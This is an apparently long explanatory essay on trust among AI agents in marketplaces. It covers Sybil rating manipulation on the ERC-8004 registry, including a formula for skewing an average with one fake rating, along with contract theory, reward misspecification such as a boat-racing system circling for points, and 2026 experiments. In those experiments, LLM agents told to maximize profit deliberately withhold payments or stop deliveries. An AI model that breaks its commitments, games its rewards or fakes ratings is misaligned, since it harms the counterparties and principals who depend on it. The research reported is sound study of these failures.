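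Stakes give honest agents less reason to win extra business through good service, because the cost of locking up money makes that business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They chose their numbers for illustration, and their model assumes that customers' ratings are genuine.

The danger in the data-cleaning market is a sudden burst of jobs. A seller that does one job at a time, with δ at 0.9, has $3,600 of future business to lose. If its excellent record lets it accept eight prepaid jobs at once, it gains $4,000 by doing them all carelessly. An agent can accept eight jobs in a second, before any buyer has opened a file. A marketplace could limit how many prepaid jobs each agent has open, but this would also slow the growth of honest agents.

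### A public registry for agents

ERC-8004, the standard with a registry that could hold certificates about an agent, also has a place for customers' ratings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025 so that agents could find and assess strangers without relying on one company's platform. It has three registries:

- **Identity.** Each agent gets a number and a token on the ledger, which points to a file describing its services. Whoever owns the token controls the agent's entry.
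- **Reputation.** Customers post a number about an agent, with optional labels such as "uptime" and a link to further evidence.
- **Validation.** Independent checkers record whether a piece of work passed, for example after running the job again or verifying a cryptographic proof.

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every entry on all three blockchains up to May 13. It found no working deployment of the validation registry, so buyers had only identities and ratings to go by.

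An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent's signed permission before a customer could rate it, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. *ERC-8004* acknowledged that even with these restrictions, the system was open to Sybil identities, which are many accounts that look independent but are run by one party. The deployed version has neither restriction. It prevents an agent's owner and authorized operators from rating the agent, but they can get around this with a new account.

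| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median network fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
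| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row shows the agents that Xiong and colleagues call functional, meaning that their files have the right format and list at least one service, whether or not the service does anything useful. The true share of working agents could therefore be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file at all.

### How to fake a rating for a quarter of a cent

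The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that often measure different things. On Base, some reviewers used the rating field to record an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" mixed five-point and hundred-point scales.

A single rating can also move the average anywhere. To shift an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker posts one rating of:

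(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. The registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to zero.

Capping each rating at 100 slows the attack but doesn't stop it. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs only two new ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. When counting only the ratings that appeared to use a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one perfect rating to pass 90.

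The cost figures in the table are the median network fee for posting one rating, because one rating is enough to lift the median agent. They leave out the small expense of setting up accounts, and lifting an agent with a long record of mediocre ratings would cost more. Xiong and colleagues compare the fee on Base with the payments that agents there received. Among agents whose payments they could trace, the median agent had taken in $0.70, or 259 times the fee. An attacker might gain much more or much less than that from a false rating.

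On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent an agent or anyone else the type of payment that x402 uses. They may have paid in some other way, but there is little public evidence that most of them were customers.

To find Sybils, the researchers traced who first put money into each reviewer's account. If several reviewers' funding led back to the same source, they flagged the whole group. Shared funding suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Customers who withdraw money from the same exchange can share a first funder, and so can users whose accounts one company set up. The test also misses an operator who funds each account separately, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates.

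Some groups' behavior makes innocent explanations harder to believe. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a single contract. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who together posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain.

Without the flagged ratings, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base have no reputation. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base, so much of the false feedback on those two chains wasn't praise. The inflation on Ethereum was also more selective, affecting 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a declared service, the ones a buyer would be most likely to hire.

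*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum by OB-David, is a little more encouraging. Up to June 9, agents with more activity on the ledger tended to have better adjusted reputations. However, OB-David doesn't treat the link as strictly causal, and activity is cheap to manufacture too.

The standard's developers expected outside services to decide which reviewers to believe and how to combine their ratings, and never meant buyers to rely on the raw average. Such a service could use the median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half of the ratings. That might help on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers posted 41.4% of the ratings. On the other two blockchains they posted more than 90%, so the median would mostly reflect their ratings. Buyers' agents also have to use the scores sensibly, which the language models in the CoopEval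 experiments often failed to do.

### Who is behind the name?

An AI agent's reputation belongs to a name, and the software behind that name can change overnight, whereas a human tradesman changes slowly. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include the language model it runs on, even though a different model can behave very differently.

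Suppose a seller earns a perfect score of 1 with a capable model, then switches to a cheap one that earns ratings of 0.2, and that buyers stay away once the score falls below 0.6. If each new rating counts for 10% of the score, the seller can sell seven jobs done with the cheap model before buyers leave, saving $500 on each, or $3,500 in total. If each rating counts for 1%, it can sell 69 and save $34,500. Giving new ratings more weight limits this damage, but it also lets one unfair rating hurt an honest seller more.

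Hardware attestation or a proof of inference could tie each rating to the exact model that did the work, so buyers would see when the model changed. But if every change starts a new record, a seller that upgrades to a better model has to accept the worse terms given to newcomers again, and may put off the upgrade. Listing each version's ratings under one seller name is a reasonable compromise, though buyers would still have to judge how far the old ratings apply to the new version.

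One model can also operate under thousands of identities. Xiong and colleagues found the same stock description of a trading agent on 49,187 registered agents. If agents share a model, their good records are not independent evidence, because a weakness in the model affects them all. But buyers can also learn about a newcomer's model from other agents that use it. They learn less about the newcomer's principal, who chooses its instructions and decides how much to spend on each job.

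Thousands of agent identities registered from one account do not always belong to one principal. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

Finally, owners can sell names. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and the ratings stay with the token. One advantage is that a seller planning to quit after its current job still has a reason to be honest if it can sell a clean name for more than $500. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis showing that private sales of names can keep sellers honest until they quit.

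A cheat could easily outbid an honest successor for an established name. Newcomers earn $556 less on their first job, so an honest successor would pay up to $556 for the name. A cheat who could use it to accept eight prepaid jobs would earn $7,200 by doing them carelessly. Buyers can see a token move on the ledger and treat its new owner as a newcomer, but they can't see a private sale of the secret key or of the company that holds it.

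### The price of names that stick

The most direct remedy is to check who owns each agent. If a registry ties an agent's name to a company or person whose papers have been verified, a cheat needs a new legal identity to start over. The owner may also have to answer in court for the damage. But owners lose privacy, and competitors may learn which firm is buying what. People without the right documents can't take part, and whoever runs the checks can shut others out too.

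Friedman and Resnick describe a way to keep most of the privacy, using a once-in-a-lifetime pseudonym that an owner can obtain only once in each market:

1. The owner creates a new pair of keys for the pseudonym.
2. It disguises the new public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends the result to an intermediary. It signs the request with the key of its real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this owner has no pseudonym in the market yet, and signs the disguised key without learning what it is.
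4. The owner removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the real public key.

Buyers can verify the signature and know that the owner can't get a second pseudonym. The intermediary knows that the owner has a pseudonym but not which one, unless it can guess from the timing. Cheats can still borrow other people's identities or set up shell companies, but each new pseudonym takes time and money. A firm with 1,000 agents would have to list them all under one pseudonym, so one careless agent would damage the reputation of the rest. Reviewers could use the same system, so each owner would count as one reviewer instead of 80.

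An owner who uses one pseudonym for everything is very accountable, but anyone can connect their activities. Using a separate pseudonym for each marketplace protects privacy better, but lets a cheat start afresh in each one. If nobody can trace a pseudonym to its owner, the courts can't reach the owner either.

Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting ratings only from customers who can point to a real payment or task. This would remove most of today's ratings, make purchases easier to trace to the buyer, and prevent people who tried a free service from rating it. The registry would also have to verify the evidence itself, because reviewers can currently attach whatever they like. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that declared a payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

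A review backed by a real payment is weak evidence if the seller paid itself. On a marketplace that charges a 2% fee, a seller could send itself $1,000 through a second account, leave a positive review and lose $20. Ten such reviews would cost $200, much less than the $556 that newcomers' dues are supposed to cost a cheat who starts over. The fee would have to be about 5.6% for ten false reviews to cost as much as the dues, and honest traders would pay it too.

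An entry fee sets the cost of a new name. A non-refundable fee of $556 would keep the seller with a δ of 0.9 honest, but it would also deter a seller who expects to earn $400 from a single job. Friedman and Resnick add that a fee large enough to deter wealthy cheats may exclude poorer participants. A few lost fees may hardly matter to an operator that can spread its spending over thousands of agents.

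A refundable deposit is easier on the seller. If the seller's cost of capital is 10% a year, tying up $556 for 30 days costs it less than $5. But somebody has to decide when the seller forfeits the deposit, which brings back the evaluator and the risk of mistakes. Letting the ratings decide automatically would be worse, because a rival could make the seller lose the deposit by posting a false rating, which costs about a quarter of a cent on Base.

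Even if a registry ensured that each rating came from a different paying customer and each seller had one permanent name, the ratings would still record only what customers noticed. A buyer might check a few rows of the cleaned dataset, find them tidy and give the top rating, without seeing the hundreds of invented addresses further down the file. If nobody traces mail returned from those addresses to the seller, p is zero, and no amount of future business makes it profitable for the seller to be careful.

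## What no contract can specify

A clause that forbids invented addresses has no effect if nobody can trace the addresses back to the seller. Economists have studied such gaps since the 1980s and have found that sensible people knowingly leave them in contracts.

### Coal, ash and ownership

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long-term contract that sets the quantity, quality and price of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to specify in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it.

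Nobody foresaw the ash. Parties also leave out events they could foresee because, as Tirole (2008) points out in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, thinking about contingencies and working out terms for them takes effort. Other terms are easy to write but impossible to enforce. Economists distinguish facts that both sides can observe from facts they can also verify, meaning prove to a judge. A plant manager might see that the mine is cutting corners and still have no evidence that would persuade a court.

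The plant and the mine can renegotiate, but the plant has no other cheap source of coal, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Economists call this hold-up. An owner who expects it may instead build the plant between several mines and pay more for transport every year, so the gap in the contract raises the owner's costs even if no mine exploits it.

One remedy is to change who decides whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that these residual rights belong to the asset's owner. If the plant buys the mine, it can order the mine to supply low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, needs permission to try a new idea and may have to give up part of the profit from it, so the manager has less reason to look for one. Hart and John Moore later developed the theory and concluded that a single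 owner should hold assets that work best together.

The buyer in the data-cleaning job could similarly run a cleaning agent itself instead of hiring a stranger's. The buyer would then control every decision that a contract with the stranger would leave open, but the stranger would have less reason to improve an agent that someone else controlled.

### Instructions to an AI system have gaps too

Even a buyer that runs its own agent has to tell the agent what to do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions during training. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

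Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. Designers can't think of every situation, and they save effort by not specifying the unlikely ones. They don't know how to reward some of the things they want, just as a court can't enforce a term that nobody can verify. They may also plan to revise the rewards later, as firms plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

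People cope with such gaps far better than an agent that only follows a reward function. Suppose a worker's contract pays for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and a worker who ignored it might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't solve the problem, because if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, nobody would care about the vase.

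Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on contract theory to warn against rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. In the data-cleaning job, an escrow program could pay the seller only if no name and address appeared twice in the file. But if two records were real orders from one repeat customer, a seller that correctly kept both would not be paid, and the buyer might be better off without that test.

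### Duplicates or repeat customers?

Suppose the contract requires the seller to "remove duplicates", and the file contains many pairs of records with the same name and address. Half the time, such pairs are data-entry errors and the seller should delete the extra records, but otherwise they are real repeat customers and the seller should keep both records.

Both choices fit the wording of the contract, but the wrong one cuts the value of the file from $1,400 to $200. The seller can find out which is right by spending $100 to trace where the records came from, on top of the usual $600 for careful work. Finding out would cost the buyer more than $600. Nobody can check whether the seller traced the records, or prove afterwards which choice was right.

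| | Seller guesses | Seller looks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to the buyer | $800 | $1,400 |
| Cost to the seller | $600 | $700 |
| Expected joint gain | $200 | $700 |

Looking raises the expected joint gain by $500. But the seller receives the same payment either way, so if it cares only about its own profit, it never looks. Neither a higher fee nor a stake would change that, because the chance of detection is zero. A buyer who understands this will pay at most $800 for the job, and the extra $500 is lost.

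Now suppose the seller uses a prosocial agent, one that gives some weight to the welfare of others as well as to its principal's. It maximizes the seller's own payoff plus λ times the total welfare of both sides. Looking costs the seller $100 and adds $500 to the total, so the agent looks if:

−100 + 500λ ≥ 0, or λ ≥ 0.2

This doesn't take much generosity. Total welfare includes the seller's own gain, so at a λ of 0.2 the agent values a dollar for the buyer one-sixth as much as a dollar for its principal. Looking adds an average of $600 to the cleaned file's value, so the seller would have the same incentive if it owned one-sixth of the file. A share would work only if someone could measure that value, while the prosocial agent looks even if nobody can.

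### The cooperation gap

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, May 2026) turns this kind of example into a theorem. The paper uses "mechanism" broadly, for rules, payments, penalties and recommendations that influence what agents do. Situations that a mechanism can't tell apart form a cell, and the mechanism has to apply the same rules throughout it. A cell is incontractible if no single set of actions is best in every situation in it. In the data-cleaning job, "the duplicates are errors" and "the duplicates are real customers" form an incontractible cell.

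They define the cooperation gap of a mechanism M as:

Δ(M) = the expected value of W*(ω) − W_SI(M, ω)

Here ω is the situation and W* is the highest total welfare possible in it. W_SI is the highest total welfare that self-interested agents can reach in a Nash equilibrium under M. In the duplicates example, the gap is $500.

The theorem states that the gap is greater than zero for every available mechanism if a condition called strict incontractibility holds. Huang and colleagues also prove that agents with a high enough λ can close the gap if they know which outcome is best. If self-interested agents have an efficient equilibrium, making them all equally prosocial doesn't destroy it.

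The theorem proves less than it may seem to, because its condition, strict incontractibility, already contains most of the conclusion. Strict incontractibility means that, with positive probability, situations arise in which no efficient outcome is an equilibrium. Self-interested agents must fall short of the best outcome in those situations and can at most match it in all others, so their average also falls short. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often the condition holds.

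Vague wording in the contract doesn't by itself rule out the efficient outcome. If the seller could tell at no cost which kind of duplicates it had, it would lose nothing by treating them correctly, and the efficient outcome would be an equilibrium even though the contract didn't distinguish the two cases.

Huang and colleagues prove that the condition holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, which includes the duplicates example, a defection leaves exactly the same evidence as good conduct, so payments are the same either way and the temptation remains. In the other, there is evidence of the defection, but the temptation is larger than any reward or penalty available to the mechanism.

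They acknowledge that the result fails if a contract can tie unlimited payments to the right outcome. Suppose the truth about the duplicates comes out after delivery with probability p, and the contract then pays the seller a bonus of b dollars if it chose correctly. Looking raises the chance of a correct choice from one-half to certainty, so it pays if:

p × b / 2 ≥ 100, or b ≥ 200 / p

| Chance that the truth comes out | Smallest bonus that makes looking pay |
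|---|---|
| 100% | $200 |
| 10% | $2,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 |
| 0% | no bonus is large enough |

With the smallest bonus, a seller that looks collects $200 on average, whatever its chance of earning the bonus, and the buyer can lower the fixed fee to offset this. But the buyer may not have $20,000 to put into escrow for a $1,000 job. A wealthier buyer could close the gap by putting up the money.

The theorem also gives little idea of how large the gap is. It guarantees only that the loss is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from any outcome that isn't the best. With 1,000 equally likely situations and a smallest loss of $10, that minimum is one cent. The true loss may be far larger, but only facts about a particular market could establish that.

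### Hidden effort and a shared pond

Huang and colleagues tested their ideas on five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Pairs of agents played 27,000 one-shot games, each either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly.

In the basic version of the game, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect, and a contract could cover that choice. In the harder version, each agent also chose high or low effort, which no contract could detect. Some pairs had no contract, and some made an unenforced agreement in plain English. For others, a separate model turned the agreement into code, which the game enforced. The researchers told some agents to maximize their own payoff and others to maximize the group's total, and gave the rest neither instruction.

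This table gives the share of hidden-effort games that reached the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models:

| Game and contract | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced agreement | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced code | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
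| Stag Hunt, no contract | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced agreement | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag Hunt, enforced code | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

In the harder version of the games, Huang and colleagues found that selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts differed by 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in the Stag Hunt. In the basic version, where contracts could cover everything that mattered, the gap was 16 points in each game, small enough to be chance. Selfish agents under enforced contracts in the harder version cooperated in 82% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 98% of Stag Hunts, but they often skimped on effort that couldn't be observed.

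The researchers set payoffs that made hiding low effort profitable, and they told the agents what to maximize. The games therefore show how a gap arises, but not how common such gaps are in real trade.

The agents with no instruction also complicate the paper's conclusion. Once they had an agreement of any kind, they reached the best outcome in 82% to 94% of games, even though nobody could check their effort. With enforced code, a prosocial instruction added only about 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 15 in the Stag Hunt. The gaps of 60 points or more come from agents told to be selfish, an instruction that a seller's principal might well give.

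Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from its choices in the basic games, with no contract and no instruction. The estimate was 4.1 or more for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for the other three. All but GPT-4o were below the 0.2 that the duplicates job requires. But the same models cooperated far more after discussing an agreement, so a λ estimated from games without one may not predict how an agent would treat a customer.

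The other experiment used GovSim, a simulation in which several agents fish from a shared pond each month. If they take too much, the stock collapses. In one version, the fish reproduce at a fixed and known rate, so the agents could write a sustainable limit into a contract. In the other, the rate varies at random.

Across 900 runs, moving from the least to the most prosocial of six settings raised the total catch by 119.6 units and made the pond last 4.15 months longer. It also cut the share of individual catches above the sustainable level by 31 percentage points. Unenforced agreements raised the total catch by only about 30 units. Enforced contracts didn't raise the catch, and they lowered it by 27.7 units when the fish reproduced at a fixed rate.

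Much of that failure came from badly drafted contracts. The agents set limits well below what the pond could sustain and rarely changed them, renegotiating in only 12.2% of rounds when a limit was provably inefficient. Selfish agents still tried to take more than a sustainable amount in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts, but the program cut their catch to the limit.

### What generosity costs

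A prosocial agent is also easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can make cooperation collapse while gaining an advantage over the others.

In the data-cleaning job, suppose a buyer has no intention of paying. Careful work would still cost the seller $600 and add $800 to total welfare. A prosocial agent would do the work anyway if:

−600 + 800λ ≥ 0, or λ ≥ 0.75

So an agent with a λ of 0.2 will look into the duplicates, and one with a λ of 0.75 or more will clean the whole file for a buyer it knows is a cheat. A prosocial agent therefore still needs escrow, and can be most useful in the part of the job that escrow doesn't cover.

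Honest competition is also a danger. A seller whose agent looks spends $100 more on each job than one whose agent guesses. If buyers can't tell them apart, they pay both the same. The more careful seller then gradually loses out, as cooperative models did in the *CoopEval* experiments when no rules supported cooperation.

A seller would gain from being prosocial if buyers could tell that it was. A buyer would pay up to $600 more for a file from an agent it knew would look, and looking costs only $100. Huang and colleagues therefore call for ways to certify that an agent is prosocial, which nobody can yet do reliably for a large language model. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code for the prosocial element, but in their experiments that element was only a line in the prompt, which a model may not follow.

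### Could agents write contracts without gaps?

If gaps in contracts persist mainly because closing them is expensive, cheap agents may close most of them. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 insight that the cost of using markets shapes how people organize production. Much of that cost comes from learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, all of which agents could potentially do at very low marginal cost. The paper argues that agents will also make it much cheaper to find out what people want, enforce commitments and verify identities, so that market designs that once worked only in theory become practical.

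Agents that are cheap to run could address the duplicates problem by agreeing on what "duplicate" means before the job starts. If a new question came up halfway through, the seller's agent could pause and ask the buyer's agent, and they could amend the contract within seconds.

The buyer could also check the records itself. Suppose its agent could trace them for $150, when this used to cost more than $600. The buyer would do so and tell the seller which records to delete. The joint gain would be $650, which is $50 less than if the seller had checked. The gap would shrink from $500 to $50 even if neither party were prosocial.

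Cheaper monitoring would also reveal more mistakes after delivery. If the chance of detecting a wrong choice rose from 1% to 10%, the necessary bonus would fall from $20,000 to $2,000. Strict incontractibility would then hold in fewer trades, and the theorem would apply to fewer of them.

This argument is strong for ordinary gaps in contracts, but some gaps would remain. Shahidi and colleagues themselves point out that a principal can't specify every unusual case its agent might meet, and may not be able to state its own preferences fully. Reducing the effort involved can also create new problems. When AI lets people apply for jobs with tailored letters almost effortlessly, employers may receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose.

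People also leave some gaps in contracts on purpose, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note. A seller that asks what happens if its model provider suspends its account reveals to the buyer that a suspension is possible. It may prefer to say nothing, even if the extra clause would be easy to draft. The agents in the GovSim experiment had repeated chances to improve their contracts but seldom did, although better models may do so more often.

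### Why contracts stay coarse

In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) give a reason to doubt that contracts will become complete. They separate front-end costs, incurred before the work starts in foreseeing events and drafting terms, from back-end costs, incurred afterwards in collecting evidence and proving what happened. They prove that even tiny front-end costs make the best contract coarse, meaning that it distinguishes only a finite number of performance levels even when performance can vary continuously.

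Suppose a contract has two levels of care, a small distance t apart, and the buyer considers adding a third between them. The new level matters only for the few sellers it suits better than the existing two, and it improves each of their results only slightly. When t is small, the total gain is at most proportional to t³. To enforce the new level, the contract must distinguish conduct just above it from conduct just below it, and the number of these comparisons is proportional to t².

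Halving t cuts the gain to about one-eighth but the cost only to one-quarter. So however little each comparison costs, drafting another level eventually stops being worthwhile.

Back-end costs alone don't have this effect, even if large. The buyer pays them only for conduct that occurs, so they act like an added production cost, and the best contract still distinguishes infinitely many levels. In this model, cheaper drafting makes contracts more precise, while cheaper proof mainly changes how much effort the buyer asks for and what it pays.

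Corrao and colleagues work out one case in full, in which a buyer hires contractors whose productivity it can't observe. The best number of effort levels is within one of:

K = 1 + β² / (12ακ)

Here κ is the front-end cost of distinguishing one effort level from another, β measures how quickly extra effort becomes more expensive, and α measures how much costs differ between productive and unproductive contractors. The value of the work to the buyer doesn't appear in the formula. Its absence may help explain why contracts worth billions of dollars still contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care".

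If α and β are both 1 and κ is 1/32, K is about 3.7, and the best contract has four levels. Each contractor does the least work that its level allows. If AI agents made drafting 100 times cheaper, K would rise to about 268. The contract would still be mathematically coarse, but few buyers would notice the difference between 268 levels of care and a continuous scale. Coarseness alone is therefore a weak objection to the argument for cheaper contracts.

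In the model, a clause helps the buyer only if the buyer can prove that someone broke it. In the duplicates example, no evidence distinguishes a seller that looked from one that guessed correctly, so even 10,000 more clauses would not give the seller a reason to look.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed a way around this in 1999. They argued that, under certain conditions, parties who can't describe future events can still write a contract in terms of the payoffs they expect. The contract wouldn't have to mention ash or duplicates. Corrao and colleagues reply that a buyer usually can't prove a breach just by claiming a loss, and has to show evidence of what the seller did. A buyer with a perfect file could lie and say it was worth only $200, which a buyer with a ruined file could say truthfully.

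Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, applies the model to AI agents and comes to a similar view. Cheaper drafting should make contracts more complete, but logs and a model's explanations of its own behavior may not meet a court's standard of proof.

### Agents whose aims are uncertain

Agents that draft more of a contract also make more of its decisions, and nobody can be certain what they are trying to achieve. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) trace this uncertainty to the incomplete instructions developers give during training. They write that even if agents are optimizers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital troubles to consider hiring an assassin.

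Two agents might negotiate 10,000 clauses in a minute and settle hundreds of them in ways neither principal would have chosen. The contract would have fewer gaps, but the instructions each principal gave its agent would still be incomplete.

This uncertainty also weakens the case for prosocial agents. Huang and colleagues' theory assumes that such an agent knows which outcome is best for everyone. But an agent with a λ of 1 could be wrong about what the buyer wants. It could check the apparent duplicates, find that they were real customers, and still delete half their records because it thought a shorter file would be more useful.

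Hadfield and Koh also raise the more hopeful possibility that developers could design agents that never shirk, whereas most people dislike work to some degree. Such agents would make much of the monitoring inside firms unnecessary, but they would help less between strangers. Tracing the records would cost the seller $100, and an agent that served the seller with perfect diligence would save that money. A human contractor in that position might trace them anyway, because people fill the gaps in their agreements with shared norms. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that do the same.

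## How present agents behave when the contract leaves room

An AI agent told to maximize profit often breaks even a clear promise if nobody enforces it. Experiments from 2026 also show that adding one sentence to the instructions prevents most of these breaches, and that models differ widely.

Breaking a clear term, exploiting an unclear one and bargaining hard are different things. In the data-cleaning job, a seller that promises to correct every address and then skips half of them breaks a clear term. If it guesses which duplicates to delete instead of tracing them, it exploits an unclear one. If it holds out for $1,200 instead of $1,000, it is only bargaining hard. The higher price moves $200 from the buyer to the seller but leaves the joint gain at $800 if they make a deal. Breaking a term or exploiting a gap usually reduces the joint gain, as careless cleaning reduces it from $800 to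 $100.

### A catering contract that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulated 11-week supply contract between a customer and a caterer, to test whether agents keep their agreements. The customer makes six payments, and in the weeks between them the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup.

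In the most uncertain version, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 a unit with equal probability, as little as half of an order may arrive, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil before the next round. Only the caterer sees these problems. The contract has to state every price, quantity and payment. Once the two sides agree on it, they can't talk, renegotiate or get refunds. The only penalty for a breach is that the other side may stop performing too.

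The three models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all from 2026. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and when nothing was uncertain, their contracts were close to the best possible. But overall, about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. In one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The agents also left out clauses for shortfalls unless the researchers prompted them to consider adding some.

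Sajja and colleagues studied performance separately. They wrote 180 contracts and had each model carry them out opposite three computed benchmark players:

- **The rational complier** earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract.
- **The rational exploiter** takes what a complier provides and gives nothing back. As a caterer it collects the payments and never cooks, and as a customer it never pays.
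- **The rational conditional complier** keeps to the contract until the other side breaks it, and then stops.

This table shows how often each model broke the contract first when its partner was the conditional complier, and how many of those breaches were deliberate:

| Model | Broke it first as customer | Deliberate | Broke it first as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
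| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | – | 3% | – |

The "deliberate" figures are preliminary. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged each breach from the agent's recorded reasoning, but 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning. Most of the other breaches were misreadings of the contract or planning failures, such as running out of ingredients.

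When GPT-5.6 Sol breached the contract as a customer, it usually withheld the final payment after the last delivery. It kept to the contract in 83% of its turns, which is consistent with making five out of six payments. In one game, Claude Opus 5, acting as a caterer, made deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

Difficulty doesn't explain these results, because the models broke contracts about as often when a competent caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance. Breaking contracts was profitable, however. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of $366 in cash and food, compared with $344 for the conditional complier. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned $54 and $55, while the benchmark earned $49. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which broke the fewest contracts as a caterer, earned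 $41.

The models were better at protecting themselves. When their partner was the exploiter and broke the contract first, they stopped performing in at least 89% of games. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react and lost about $20 as a caterer before it stopped.

Defection does not clearly rise or fall with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol defected most as a customer and Claude Opus 5 defected most as a caterer, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, ranked second in one role and last in the other. In the CoopEval games, the oldest model cooperated most, but three current models are too few to establish a trend.

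Every term in these contracts was explicit, so ContractSim measures what agents do when enforcement is missing and provides little direct evidence about how they handle unclear wording. Still, an agent that withholds a payment it plainly owes seems unlikely to spend $100 tracing ambiguous duplicates for a stranger.

### What one sentence in the prompt changes

Sajja and colleagues first prompted each agent to maximize its own utility or profit, without mentioning keeping promises. They then tried adding a sentence to the prompt. In one version, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract first and to plan ahead so that it wouldn't have to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. With such guidance, the rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

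The second version worked because the agents believed the prompt, although no future contracts existed. It therefore tested the effect of believing in an institution rather than of the institution itself.

Agents earned less when they kept their promises. With both sentences in the prompt, the customers' earnings fell towards the benchmark, so the customers lost most of what they had gained by cheating. The caterers' earnings ended up well below the benchmark. Planning honest deliveries with unreliable supplies is hard, and the models probably did it less well than the benchmark's exact calculation.

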